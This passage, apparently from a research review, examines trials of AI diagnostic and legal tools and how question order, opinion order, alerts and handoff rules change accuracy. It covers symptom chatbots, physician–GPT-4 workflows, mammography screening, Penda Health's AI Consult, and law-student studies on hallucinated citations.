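One comparison in the study is more favorable to the model. Two of the three doctors read each conversation and wrote their own lists of five diagnoses, and the third judged all the lists without knowing who had written them. The AI was right where a doctor was wrong about two and a half times as often as the reverse. The AI and the doctors did about equally well when the doctors felt confident, and the AI's lead came from conversations that left the doctors unsure. A capable model can apparently make up for some missing information, perhaps because it has a better sense of which illnesses are common. But the doctors worked from a chat that someone else had conducted, and they might have done better if they had asked their own questions.

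Even when the AI asked questions, its diagnoses were less accurate in real conversations than on prepared cases. Gemini's first five guesses included the right diagnosis 91.5% of the time on 50 short written cases for testing symptom checkers, compared with 72.6% in the Fitbit conversations. The written cases averaged 78 words and the conversations 748. Part of the accuracy gap must come from mistakes in the diagnoses that participants reported, since a written case has a known answer.

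### From the list to a decision

SymptomAI measured only the accuracy of the AI's list of conditions. In the Oxford trial, at most about half of the users who saw a relevant condition from GPT-4o later named one themselves. If the same proportion held for Fitbit users, a 28-point gain in the accuracy of the AI's lists would become a gain of about 15 points in the accuracy of what users believed they had. The effect on what they did about it could be even smaller.

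An experiment in Germany in March 2024 measured people's decisions. The researchers gave each of 600 people one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and looking after themselves. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks users a structured set of questions about their symptoms, and chose again.

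| Correct decisions | Ada, before and after | ChatGPT, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% → 64.5% | 54.8% → 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% → 81.8% | 68.2% → 90.9% |
| Cases for a doctor's appointment | 82.8% → 83.4% | 83.8% → 85.7% |
| Cases for self-care | 13.1% → 36.9% | 16.3% → 8.1% |

Ada improved decisions by 11.3 points overall, which removed about a quarter of the errors, while ChatGPT made no difference. Almost all of Ada's gain came from people who had planned to see a doctor and learned that they could safely stay at home, which saves appointments and worry. The gain does not show that Ada prevented more of the dangerous errors, in which someone with an emergency stays at home. People got better at recognising emergencies with both tools, and slightly more so with ChatGPT, but neither change was statistically significant and, judging by the percentages, only about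 22 people in each group had an emergency case.

The experiment is also weak evidence about whether asking questions helps. The researchers entered the symptoms into both tools themselves and showed participants the results, and they gave ChatGPT the whole description in a single message. Participants had no chance to forget a symptom, so the experiment could not measure the main benefit of asking questions. Ada and ChatGPT also differ in their medical data, in how they weigh one illness against another and in how they present the result. Ada gives figures such as "4 out of 100 people" beside a possible diagnosis, which some users found helpful. Any of these differences could have produced the 11 points.

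The same researchers interviewed 24 people who used the tools themselves, and some of their answers point to a problem with SymptomAI's format. People who received several very different diagnoses sometimes felt unable to sort them out and decided to see a doctor as soon as possible. One person had been fairly sure that the case was not urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. A list of five diagnoses is more likely to contain the right one than a list of two, but it also gives people more possibilities to worry about.

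*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on patients' intentions and the care they actually sought after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. They found that the platform reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health care. This supports the use of such tools in general, but it doesn't separate the effect of the questions from that of the advice.

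### Will people wait for an answer?

A protocol only helps people who finish it. Someone who types in a symptom and gets a question back may feel that the chatbot is stalling and switch to another one.

Another Google team began its study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), by interviewing 33 people in three rounds while each used chatbots for a health question of their own. In the first round, ten people compared a chatbot that answered immediately with one that had to ask between four and ten questions first. Across the interviews, participants valued the questions, even when the questions delayed the answer by several turns.

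The team used what it learned to build a "Wayfinding AI", which asks for missing context, and tested it with 130 American adults. Each person used both this chatbot and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, each for at least three minutes, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants rated the Wayfinding AI significantly higher for helpfulness, the relevance of its questions and how well it fitted their situation. They also rated it significantly higher for how efficiently it gave them useful information, even though it asked them to do more.

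But this larger study did not test whether people will wait for an answer, because the Wayfinding AI showed its questions on the left of the screen and its best answer so far on the right. The support for delaying the answer comes from the interviews, with a small number of people who had agreed to spend an hour with a researcher and could not leave as easily as they could have at home.

The 130-person study simultaneously changed the protocol, the screen layout and the model, since the team had trained the Wayfinding AI further to ask good questions. The ratings measure satisfaction, not whether the answers were accurate.

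### The costs of asking first

About 40,000 people enrolled in the SymptomAI study, but only 13,917 completed a conversation. Many of the rest may have had no symptoms to discuss. Breda and colleagues do not break the completion figure down by version, so it isn't clear whether the questions led people to drop out.

Dropout could cancel the benefit of asking questions first. As a rough calculation, suppose that 100 people would finish an open chat, and 47 of them would get a list that includes the right diagnosis. With questions, about 75% of those who finish get such a list, so 63 people would have to finish for the same number to benefit. If the questions drove away more than 37 of the 100, and those people got no help elsewhere, the protocol would do more harm than good, even though its accuracy score would be far higher. Dropout could also inflate that score. If people with vague symptoms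 or little patience quit the interview but would have finished an open chat, the interview would seem more accurate partly because its hardest cases had left.

Delay is a more serious problem in an emergency. Under the fixed clinical questions, someone with a sudden, severe headache might have to say whether heat or ice helps, and how the pain affects their work, before reaching the end. The instructions placed the advice to seek urgent care after the final diagnosis, and none of the four questioning versions had an explicit rule to stop the interview at a danger sign, though the model might have done so anyway. Clinic staff can step in if the model doesn't stop, but a person alone at home has no such protection. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which doctors watched every chat and could stop it.

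The accuracy figures don't show how much this matters, because they count all diagnoses equally and because people in an emergency are unlikely to join a research study in a fitness app.

But skipping the questions can also be dangerous. In the Oxford trial's brain haemorrhage case, one question about how the headache began could have changed GPT-4o's advice to lie down. The order of the questions therefore matters more for safety than their number. A protocol could first ask about the few signs that call for an ambulance, hand the person over at once if any is present, and take the rest of the history only if none is.

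A chatbot can also give a provisional answer while it keeps asking questions. SymptomAI's running-diagnosis version gave a provisional diagnosis and recommended next steps after every reply, and it still clearly beat open chat (p = 0.003), so the questions evidently helped without delaying the answer. But people may take the first guess as final and leave before the question that would have changed it. A provisional answer such as "see a doctor today unless the next two questions rule it out" would be safer to leave with than "probably a tension headache", but neither Google study tested how people act on an interim answer when they stop early.

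## How do working order and handoff rules change what clinicians get from AI?

Doctors know which facts of a case matter, but access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve their scores in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The study randomly assigned 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine to work through written cases using the usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

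The physicians had used GPT-4 in open chat. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts, or had settled on a diagnosis early and dismissed the model's correct suggestions when they contradicted it. The trial tested neither explanation. But both concern how the physicians worked with GPT-4 rather than the model's medical knowledge, so some of the same researchers then tried a different way of working.

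### Who gives an opinion first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 customised with a system prompt, without retraining. They instructed the model to analyse the case independently of the doctor and then compare the two analyses. The comparison listed each possible diagnosis, who had proposed it (the doctor, the AI or both) and the evidence for and against it. Doctors could then question the AI about any of this before giving their final answers.

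The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of two orders. In the AI-first order, doctors pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before writing anything. In the doctor-first order, they wrote a full set of answers using the usual sources, pasted these in with the case, read the AI's analysis and the comparison, and then had to revise or confirm their answers. Everyone had an hour for up to six cases from the earlier trial.

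| | Average score | Gain over usual sources (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with the usual sources | 75% | |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The two orders did not differ reliably. AI-first was 3 points ahead (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, AI-first was 8.9 points ahead, a statistically significant difference. However, this was one of several comparisons in a study that Everett and colleagues call exploratory.

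Neither group of doctors outscored the AI working alone. The paper gives the AI's score as 87% in one place and 90% in another, but the conclusion holds for both.

The trial's two groups differed in more than working order. The doctor-first group saw the comparison straight after the AI's analysis, while the AI-first group could choose whether to look at it. Nobody in the trial used ordinary GPT-4, so the results don't directly show how much the comparison table or the rest of the system prompt contributed. The 75% in the top row is the doctor-first group's score on its own first answers, not a separate group's score, so some of the 6.8-point gain may have come from looking at the case a second time.

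Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working because only the doctors with AI did better than in the earlier trial. Their gain was 2 points in open chat and 7 to 10 points with the customised system. Both trials used the same cases and marking scheme, and scores were about the same for doctors without AI (74% and 75%) and for the AI alone (medians of 92% and 89.5%). If they are right, a system prompt added 5 to 8 points with roughly the same model.

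That estimate is uncertain because the two trials' confidence intervals overlap and the trials involved different doctors. In the earlier trial, 32% of the doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. Experience with AI could account for part of the gain.

The doctor-first order also affected the AI's analysis. Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group and checked whether the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's own diagnoses. It did in 3% of the AI-first cases, where the AI had not seen the doctor's answers, and in 48% of the doctor-first cases, where it had. Although the system prompt instructed the model to disregard the doctor's answers, they still sometimes influenced it. A doctor who reads such a "second opinion" may mistake repetition of their own diagnoses for independent agreement. Software could prevent this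 by first sending the model only the case, then adding the doctor's answers for the comparison.

The prompt also did not fully enforce the protocol. The AI left out the comparison in 10% of doctor-first cases, and six of the 43 doctors in that group did not always follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their answers.

### When the AI is wrong

The usual argument for letting the doctor go first is that it protects against bad advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured how much damage bad advice does. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers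 inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Looking at the advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of doctors in each group did. The trial varied whether the advice was right but not the protocol, and it had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

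Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, also called overreliance. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would have the same effect. The trial can't settle this, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. An experiment could settle it by giving doctors identical wrong advice labeled as coming from different sources.

The best protocol depends on which reading is right. If doctors defer to AI in particular, the protocol should protect their own judgement, for example by having them write down a diagnosis first or by hiding the AI's advice on the kinds of case it handles badly. If any wrong information, such as a mistaken referral letter, would mislead them as much, a warning about AI will not help much. Doctors would need to check each suggestion against the evidence, whatever its source, and the most direct remedy would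 be an AI that is wrong less often.

Under either reading, the harm depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much damage each error does. The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, only three of which had flawed advice. If the errors did no damage to the other three, doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each case with flawed advice. Doctors misled in this way in 10% of cases would then lose 2.8 points overall. A model upgrade that halved the number of errors would reduce that loss by 1.4 points, and so would a protocol that halved the damage from each error. This assumes that doctors stay equally watchful, but they may check less as errors become rarer.

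Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's analysis doesn't fully protect doctors from changing it for the worse. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who worked in this order improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the analysis, and made them worse in 12.

### Keeping the doctor and the AI apart

The order mattered more in two of the four studies that Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025) report in *Five Degrees of Separation*. In one, 14 radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee scans. They saw the AI's advice from the start for half of the scans, and only after giving their own diagnosis for the other half. In another, 44 medical professionals, randomly divided between the same two orders, classified 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. In the remaining two studies, on spine X-rays and endoscopy videos,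 everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice.

The researchers also worked out what would happen if the doctor never saw the AI's advice. The doctor's diagnosis would stand if the AI agreed with it. If the AI disagreed, a second doctor would diagnose the case without knowing about the disagreement, and the majority would decide.

| Correct diagnoses | Knee scans | ECGs | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
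|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Doctor sees the AI's advice first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Doctor answers first, then sees the advice | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second doctor if the first and the AI disagree | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's advice scored 7 points lower on the knee scans and 16 points lower on the ECGs. This is probably because people stick to an answer once they have committed to it, whether the advice against it is good or bad. When the AI is right more often than the doctor, as it was in both studies, sticking to the first answer does more harm than good. But these figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and a hospital that mainly fears the AI's errors would want to see them separately. Cabitza and colleagues also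 expect doctors who answer first to depend less on AI and keep more of their skill, but they did not measure either effect.

The second-doctor rule did best in three of the four studies, although on the X-rays its lead over the doctor-first order was not significant. Simple arithmetic explains why it works. On the knee scans, the doctors were right 76% of the time and the AI 80%. If their errors are independent, the final diagnosis is correct in three situations:

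- The first doctor and the AI are both right: 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%.
- The first doctor is wrong, and the AI and the second doctor are right: 0.24 × 0.80 × 0.76 = 14.6%.
- The AI is wrong, and both doctors are right: 0.76 × 0.20 × 0.76 = 11.6%.

These add up to 87%, which matches the table. The same arithmetic explains why the rule failed on the ECGs. Readers were right only 54% of the time, so the second reader often overruled a correct AI, and the result was worse than the AI alone. In endoscopy the formula predicts 89% but the rule reached only 85%, perhaps because some cases are hard for everyone, so errors are not independent.

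These studies don't show that the rule works in practice, because the researchers simulated it from answers participants had already given. Doctors might behave differently if they knew they were seeing only disputed cases. The rule also uses more labour, since the AI and the first doctor disagreed on 32% of the knee-scan cases, and each of those would need a second doctor. The table has no row for two doctors without AI, so it can't show how much of the gain, if any, comes from the extra doctor.

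### One radiologist or two?

The MASAI trial tested a similar rule with real patients in Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. An AI first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas in the images for the radiologists.

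The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this procedure or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 29% more cancers with the AI procedure (6.4 per 1,000 women) than with the standard one (5.0 per 1,000). Their reading workload fell by 44%, from two readings per examination to little more than one, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

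Detecting more cancers is not automatically a benefit, since screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm. A better check is the number of interval cancers, those that screening missed and that came to light before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports these results, and the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* puts the reduction in interval cancers at 12%. That showed that the AI procedure was not worse than two readers, but not that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with the AI procedure, by 6.7 percentage points, and 98.5% of healthy women got a correct all-clear under each procedure.

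The trial changed the protocol and introduced the AI at the same time. Women in the comparison group had two readers and no AI, and no group had both the AI's marks and two readers for every examination. The trial therefore shows that the whole package is at least as safe as standard care and takes much less work. It is unclear whether the extra cancers were found because of the marks or because of how the risk score directed the radiologists' attention. The workload must have fallen mainly because of the rule, since adding marks alone would still have left two people reading every image.

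Other trials have used AI for the same job under different rules. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which the mammography review also covers, one radiologist with AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, which established only that the arrangement was no worse. AI with no radiologist found 2% fewer cancers, which was also within the margin the researchers had set. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement from the same trial, in which two radiologists read without seeing the AI's results and any examination above a set risk score went to a joint discussion, even if neither had picked it out. This did better than conventional reading. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the rules, since the trials took place in different settings and the review advises against pooling them because they addressed different questions.

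### An alert that the clinician can't skip

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, uses AI to check its clinicians' work during patient visits. Most are clinical officers, who study for three years and then do a year's supervised internship. The first version of the tool, AI Consult, ran only when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

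Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a second version that runs by itself. Whenever the clinician finishes with a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, GPT-4o reviews the record so far and returns a colour:

- **Green** means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns, and the clinician can open the advice or ignore it.
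- **Red** means a possible danger to the patient. A pop-up appears, and the clinician must view and acknowledge it before going on, but can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda worked out by trial and error when to interrupt clinicians. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about taking it back. Early versions also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. Penda found that fast replies did more to get clinicians to use the tool than the better reasoning of slower models, which is partly why it chose GPT-4o. A more capable but slower model could therefore have made the tool less useful in this setting.

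From January to April 2025, Penda gave a random half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Outside doctors then judged the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used it. The error rates below are estimates calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Errors removed | Errors removed in the first month |
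|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The last column covers an initial period in which clinicians had been trained to use the tool but nobody followed up. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was nearly the same among clinicians without the tool, for whom the software recorded alerts but did not show them. Penda then got respected colleagues in each clinic to promote the tool, coached people individually and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%, as clinicians began to avoid mistakes before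 any alert appeared.

The tool's effect on treatment errors roughly tripled while the model stayed the same, so this is some of the better evidence that what an institution does around a model matters. However, the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and Penda did not randomise the coaching. Its engineers also sped up the replies and adjusted the alerts during the first month, so the increase can't be attributed to coaching alone.

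The study compared clinicians with and without the tool, and everyone who had it worked under the same alert rule, so the results don't show whether a compulsory red alert does more than an optional one. The doctors who judged the visits did so from the notes alone, and pairs of them agreed only moderately on what counted as an error. If the alerts prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

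*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, again using GPT-4o, and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The tool may have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused up to one.

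Experts again gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. The better plans didn't clearly benefit patients, perhaps because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. With so few failures to prevent, even a useful tool would need a very large trial to show that it helps. One clinical officer told WNYC, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A 14-day average over thousands of patients with coughs and fevers could easily hide a case like that.

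Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 92% of the AI's advice safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72%. So forcing clinicians to look at an alert usually did not get them to act on it fully. Underuse of good advice appears to have been a bigger problem here than overreliance.

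This trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier one had the coaching and the peer comparisons. That might explain the weaker result, but the earlier study didn't find a clear benefit for patients either. In its follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A doctor who watches the conversation

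In all of these examples, a clinician examines the patient or reads the image. Google's AMIE, a chatbot built on Gemini, interviews the patient before the clinician does. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care clinic in Boston with patients who had booked an urgent appointment. Up to five days before the appointment, AMIE asked patients about their symptoms, summarised their answers for them to correct, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. The clinician received a transcript of the conversation and a summary.

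A doctor watched every conversation live on a shared screen and had to stop it if the patient was at risk of harming themselves or someone else, if the AI caused serious distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end the session. The doctor also spoke to each patient afterwards to correct any mistakes.

None of the 100 completed conversations had to be stopped. The doctor stepped in three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. For the 98 patients who attended their appointment, AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%.

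These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the handoff rule, because the study never varied it and had no comparison group without a watching doctor or without AMIE. Even if 3% of such conversations needed stopping, 100 in a row would pass without a stop about one time in 20. The patients were also at lower risk than average, since clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

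Halfway through the study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. They expected little difference in quality. The switch downgraded the model while the protocol stayed the same, but with about 50 patients before it, about 50 after and no randomisation, a comparison could have revealed only a very large effect.

A hospital could not easily afford to have a doctor watch every chat, so wider use would depend more on the other handoff, from AMIE to the clinician who sees the patient. That handoff was less reliable. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read the conversation or the summary before the appointment.

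## In legal work, what prevents more errors: a newer model or a better procedure?

Citations of nonexistent cases are easier to count than wrong diagnoses, because anyone can look up whether a case cited in a brief exists. Researchers at the University of Minnesota Law School have led three randomised trials with law students, each with newer models than the last.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the first experiment, from the summer of 2023. They trained 60 students for several hours to use GPT-4. The students then drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a memo to a client, with access to GPT-4 assigned at random. GPT-4 cut the time they took by 12% to 32%, depending on the task, but barely changed their grades, which were given by graders who did not know who had used AI. The differences ranged from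 a loss of 0.07 points to a gain of 0.24 on a four-point scale. On the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, the weakest students gained most.

### A newer model and a document search

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two newer tools in October 2024. One was o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model from OpenAI that works through a problem before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a legal research tool that uses retrieval.

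When a lawyer types a question into a retrieval tool, the software searches a database of cases and statutes. It adds the most relevant passages to the question, and the model writes an answer based on them, usually with links to the sources. A model without retrieval has only the patterns it learned in training, so it can produce a plausible name for a case that doesn't exist. Retrieval is part of the system around the model, whereas a rule that the lawyer must open every link before filing would be an interaction protocol.

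Each student completed six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports which assignments improved:

| Assignment | Better with o1-preview? | Better with Vincent? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal memo | Yes | Yes |
| Analysis of a complaint | Yes | Yes |
| Motion to consolidate cases | Yes | Yes |
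| Persuasive letter | Yes | No clear gain |
| Email to a client | No clear gain | Yes |
| Non-disclosure agreement | No clear gain | No clear gain |

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the size of the effects in the original working paper, which had 127 participants:

| | No AI | o1-preview | Vincent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gain, in the four assignments that improved | | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
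| Time saved, in five of the six assignments | | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Productivity gain | | 34% to 140% | 38% to 115% |
| Hallucinations found | 4 | 11 | 3 |

Productivity here means the quality score divided by the minutes taken, so a student who did equally good work in half the time would be 100% more productive. The gains were largest for the persuasive letter and the complaint analysis. In the published version of the paper, the significant gains range from 50% to 130%. Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives the sample as 137 students in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*

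With o1-preview, the students' analysis was deeper in three of the six assignments, but they also handed in more invented material. With Vincent, they handed in about as much invented material as they did without AI. The overall quality score hides this difference because it averages the graders' ratings for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. Better analysis could therefore make up for a lapse in accuracy, which a court would not allow if it found a nonexistent case in a brief.

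However, the counts are small. Each of the 127 students did two assignments per condition, so 11 hallucinations is about four per 100 assignments, compared with one or two in the other conditions. If the hallucinations were independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in eight, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 3 about one time in 17. Neither tool consistently improved accuracy, and Vincent reduced it in one assignment.

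The trial also can't show whether retrieval caused Vincent's low count. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), vLex built Vincent on GPT-4o, so the trial compared GPT-4o with retrieval to o1-preview without it. A factorial experiment would also have included GPT-4o without retrieval and o1-preview with it. Without those two groups, it is unclear whether o1-preview invented more because it had no documents to work from or because it was more prone to invention than GPT-4o. It is also unclear whether o1-preview's analysis would still have been better if both models had used retrieval.

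Vincent also supplies ready-made prompts based on the task and the documents a user uploads. These prompts are closer to a protocol because they change what the user asks. Schwarcz and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about the prompts' value and suspected that they would matter less as models got better at working out what a user needs.

### How often retrieval still fails

Three hallucinations in roughly 250 assignments is a low rate, but retrieval tools have done worse in tests with harder questions. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2025) assessed leading legal research tools and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites rates of 17% to 34% for the Lexis and Westlaw tools and 43% for GPT-4 alone. By those figures, the best retrieval tool hallucinated about 60%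 less often than GPT-4, and the worst about 20% less often.

The two sets of results measure different things. The higher rates count wrong answers to difficult research questions, including false statements about real law, and nobody had a chance to correct them. The students worked on ordinary assignments and could fix or leave out what the AI produced. Clio argues that with retrieval, tools invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones. If so, the remaining errors are harder to catch, because the citation leads to a real case.

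Model upgrades can also remove a large share of errors. Clio cites a benchmark on which 22% of responses from OpenAI's o3 contained a major factual error, compared with 4.8% from GPT-5. That 78% reduction is larger than the best retrieval tool's advantage over GPT-4. However, the benchmark did not test legal research, and it measured models working without a lawyer.

### AI at the start or only at the end

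The third trial, which Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz published in April 2026, varied when students used AI. About 100 second- and third-year students worked on an unfamiliar area of law, restrictions that bind later owners of personal property. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and the other half could use it only for the final revision. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four tasks:

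| Task | Time limit | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the law from five sources | 75 minutes | Early-AI group only | Early-AI group did much better |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | Nobody | Early-AI group did no worse |
| Apply the law to a client's case | 60 minutes | Nobody | Early-AI group did better |
| Revise the client memo | 20 minutes | Everyone | Weak memos improved, strong ones got worse |

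University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* puts the improvement in the first task at 50–70%. Quality gains grew from almost nothing with GPT-4 to 10–28% with o1-preview and at least 50% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is some of the best evidence in law that newer models help, but the tasks and grading also changed. Gemini also had the relevant sources in the third trial, so it did not have to find or remember them.

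Bednar and colleagues had predicted that students who relied on AI early would understand the law less well and do worse once they had to work without AI. They found no loss of comprehension, and the early-AI group wrote better memos on the client's case without AI. Schwarcz said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that AI had helped the students understand the rules. The group's advantage on the later memos disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first memo.

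Another possible explanation is that the early-AI group had better notes, because students could consult their first memo while writing the second. An advantage from better notes would also disappear after adjustment for the first memo, even if the group understood no more than the others. The closed-book test could have separated the two explanations, but with six questions it could have missed a modest difference in understanding. Letting only half of each group keep their notes would have been a stronger test.

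The researchers also gave the early-AI students a protocol, telling them to upload the sources, ask Gemini for a summary of the rule, read the sources themselves to check it, and ask about anything unclear. No group used Gemini at this stage without those instructions, so the benefit may depend on the checking. A student who just pasted in Gemini's answer might have learned much less.

A reader of Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for the students without AI to absorb the material. The research team replied that the packet was only 12 pages long and that these students had used 69 minutes on average. The team could not say how much of that time the students spent reading. It accepted that the neat division into tasks was artificial and might be one reason AI helped.

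#### Why did strong memos get worse?

Schwarcz speculated that the last result occurred because students were tired after nearly three hours and had only 20 minutes left. Gemini may have made small changes that turned precise wording ambiguous, and the students didn't notice because they already knew what they had meant. If he is right, the same model helped at the start of the job and harmed good work at the end, which would be a clear effect of procedure.

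However, some of this pattern would appear even if AI had no effect. A memo's grade depends partly on luck, such as how a grader reads an unclear paragraph. The memos with the highest grades had more good luck than average, so their grades would tend to fall the second time, and the lowest grades would tend to rise for the same reason. Everyone revised with AI, so there is no comparison group to show how large this effect was, or whether tired people revising for 20 minutes without AI would also have made good memos worse.

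The researchers advise lawyers to use AI for narrow, well-defined parts of a job and to avoid it when they are tired or rushed. This advice is reasonable, but the trial did not test the effect of following it. The trial also did not test whether years of early AI use would stop young lawyers from learning to read cases for themselves, which Schwarcz considers the bigger risk. Seeing the AI's work early was at least not harmful in the short run, as with the doctors who did slightly better when they read the AI's analysis first.

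### Checking that cited cases exist

None of these trials required a separate check before students handed in their work, though courts expect one. In 2023, a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions on such material. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

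Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 14 American cases involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

A checklist for this problem needs several items, because different checks catch different errors. Hicks distinguishes four:

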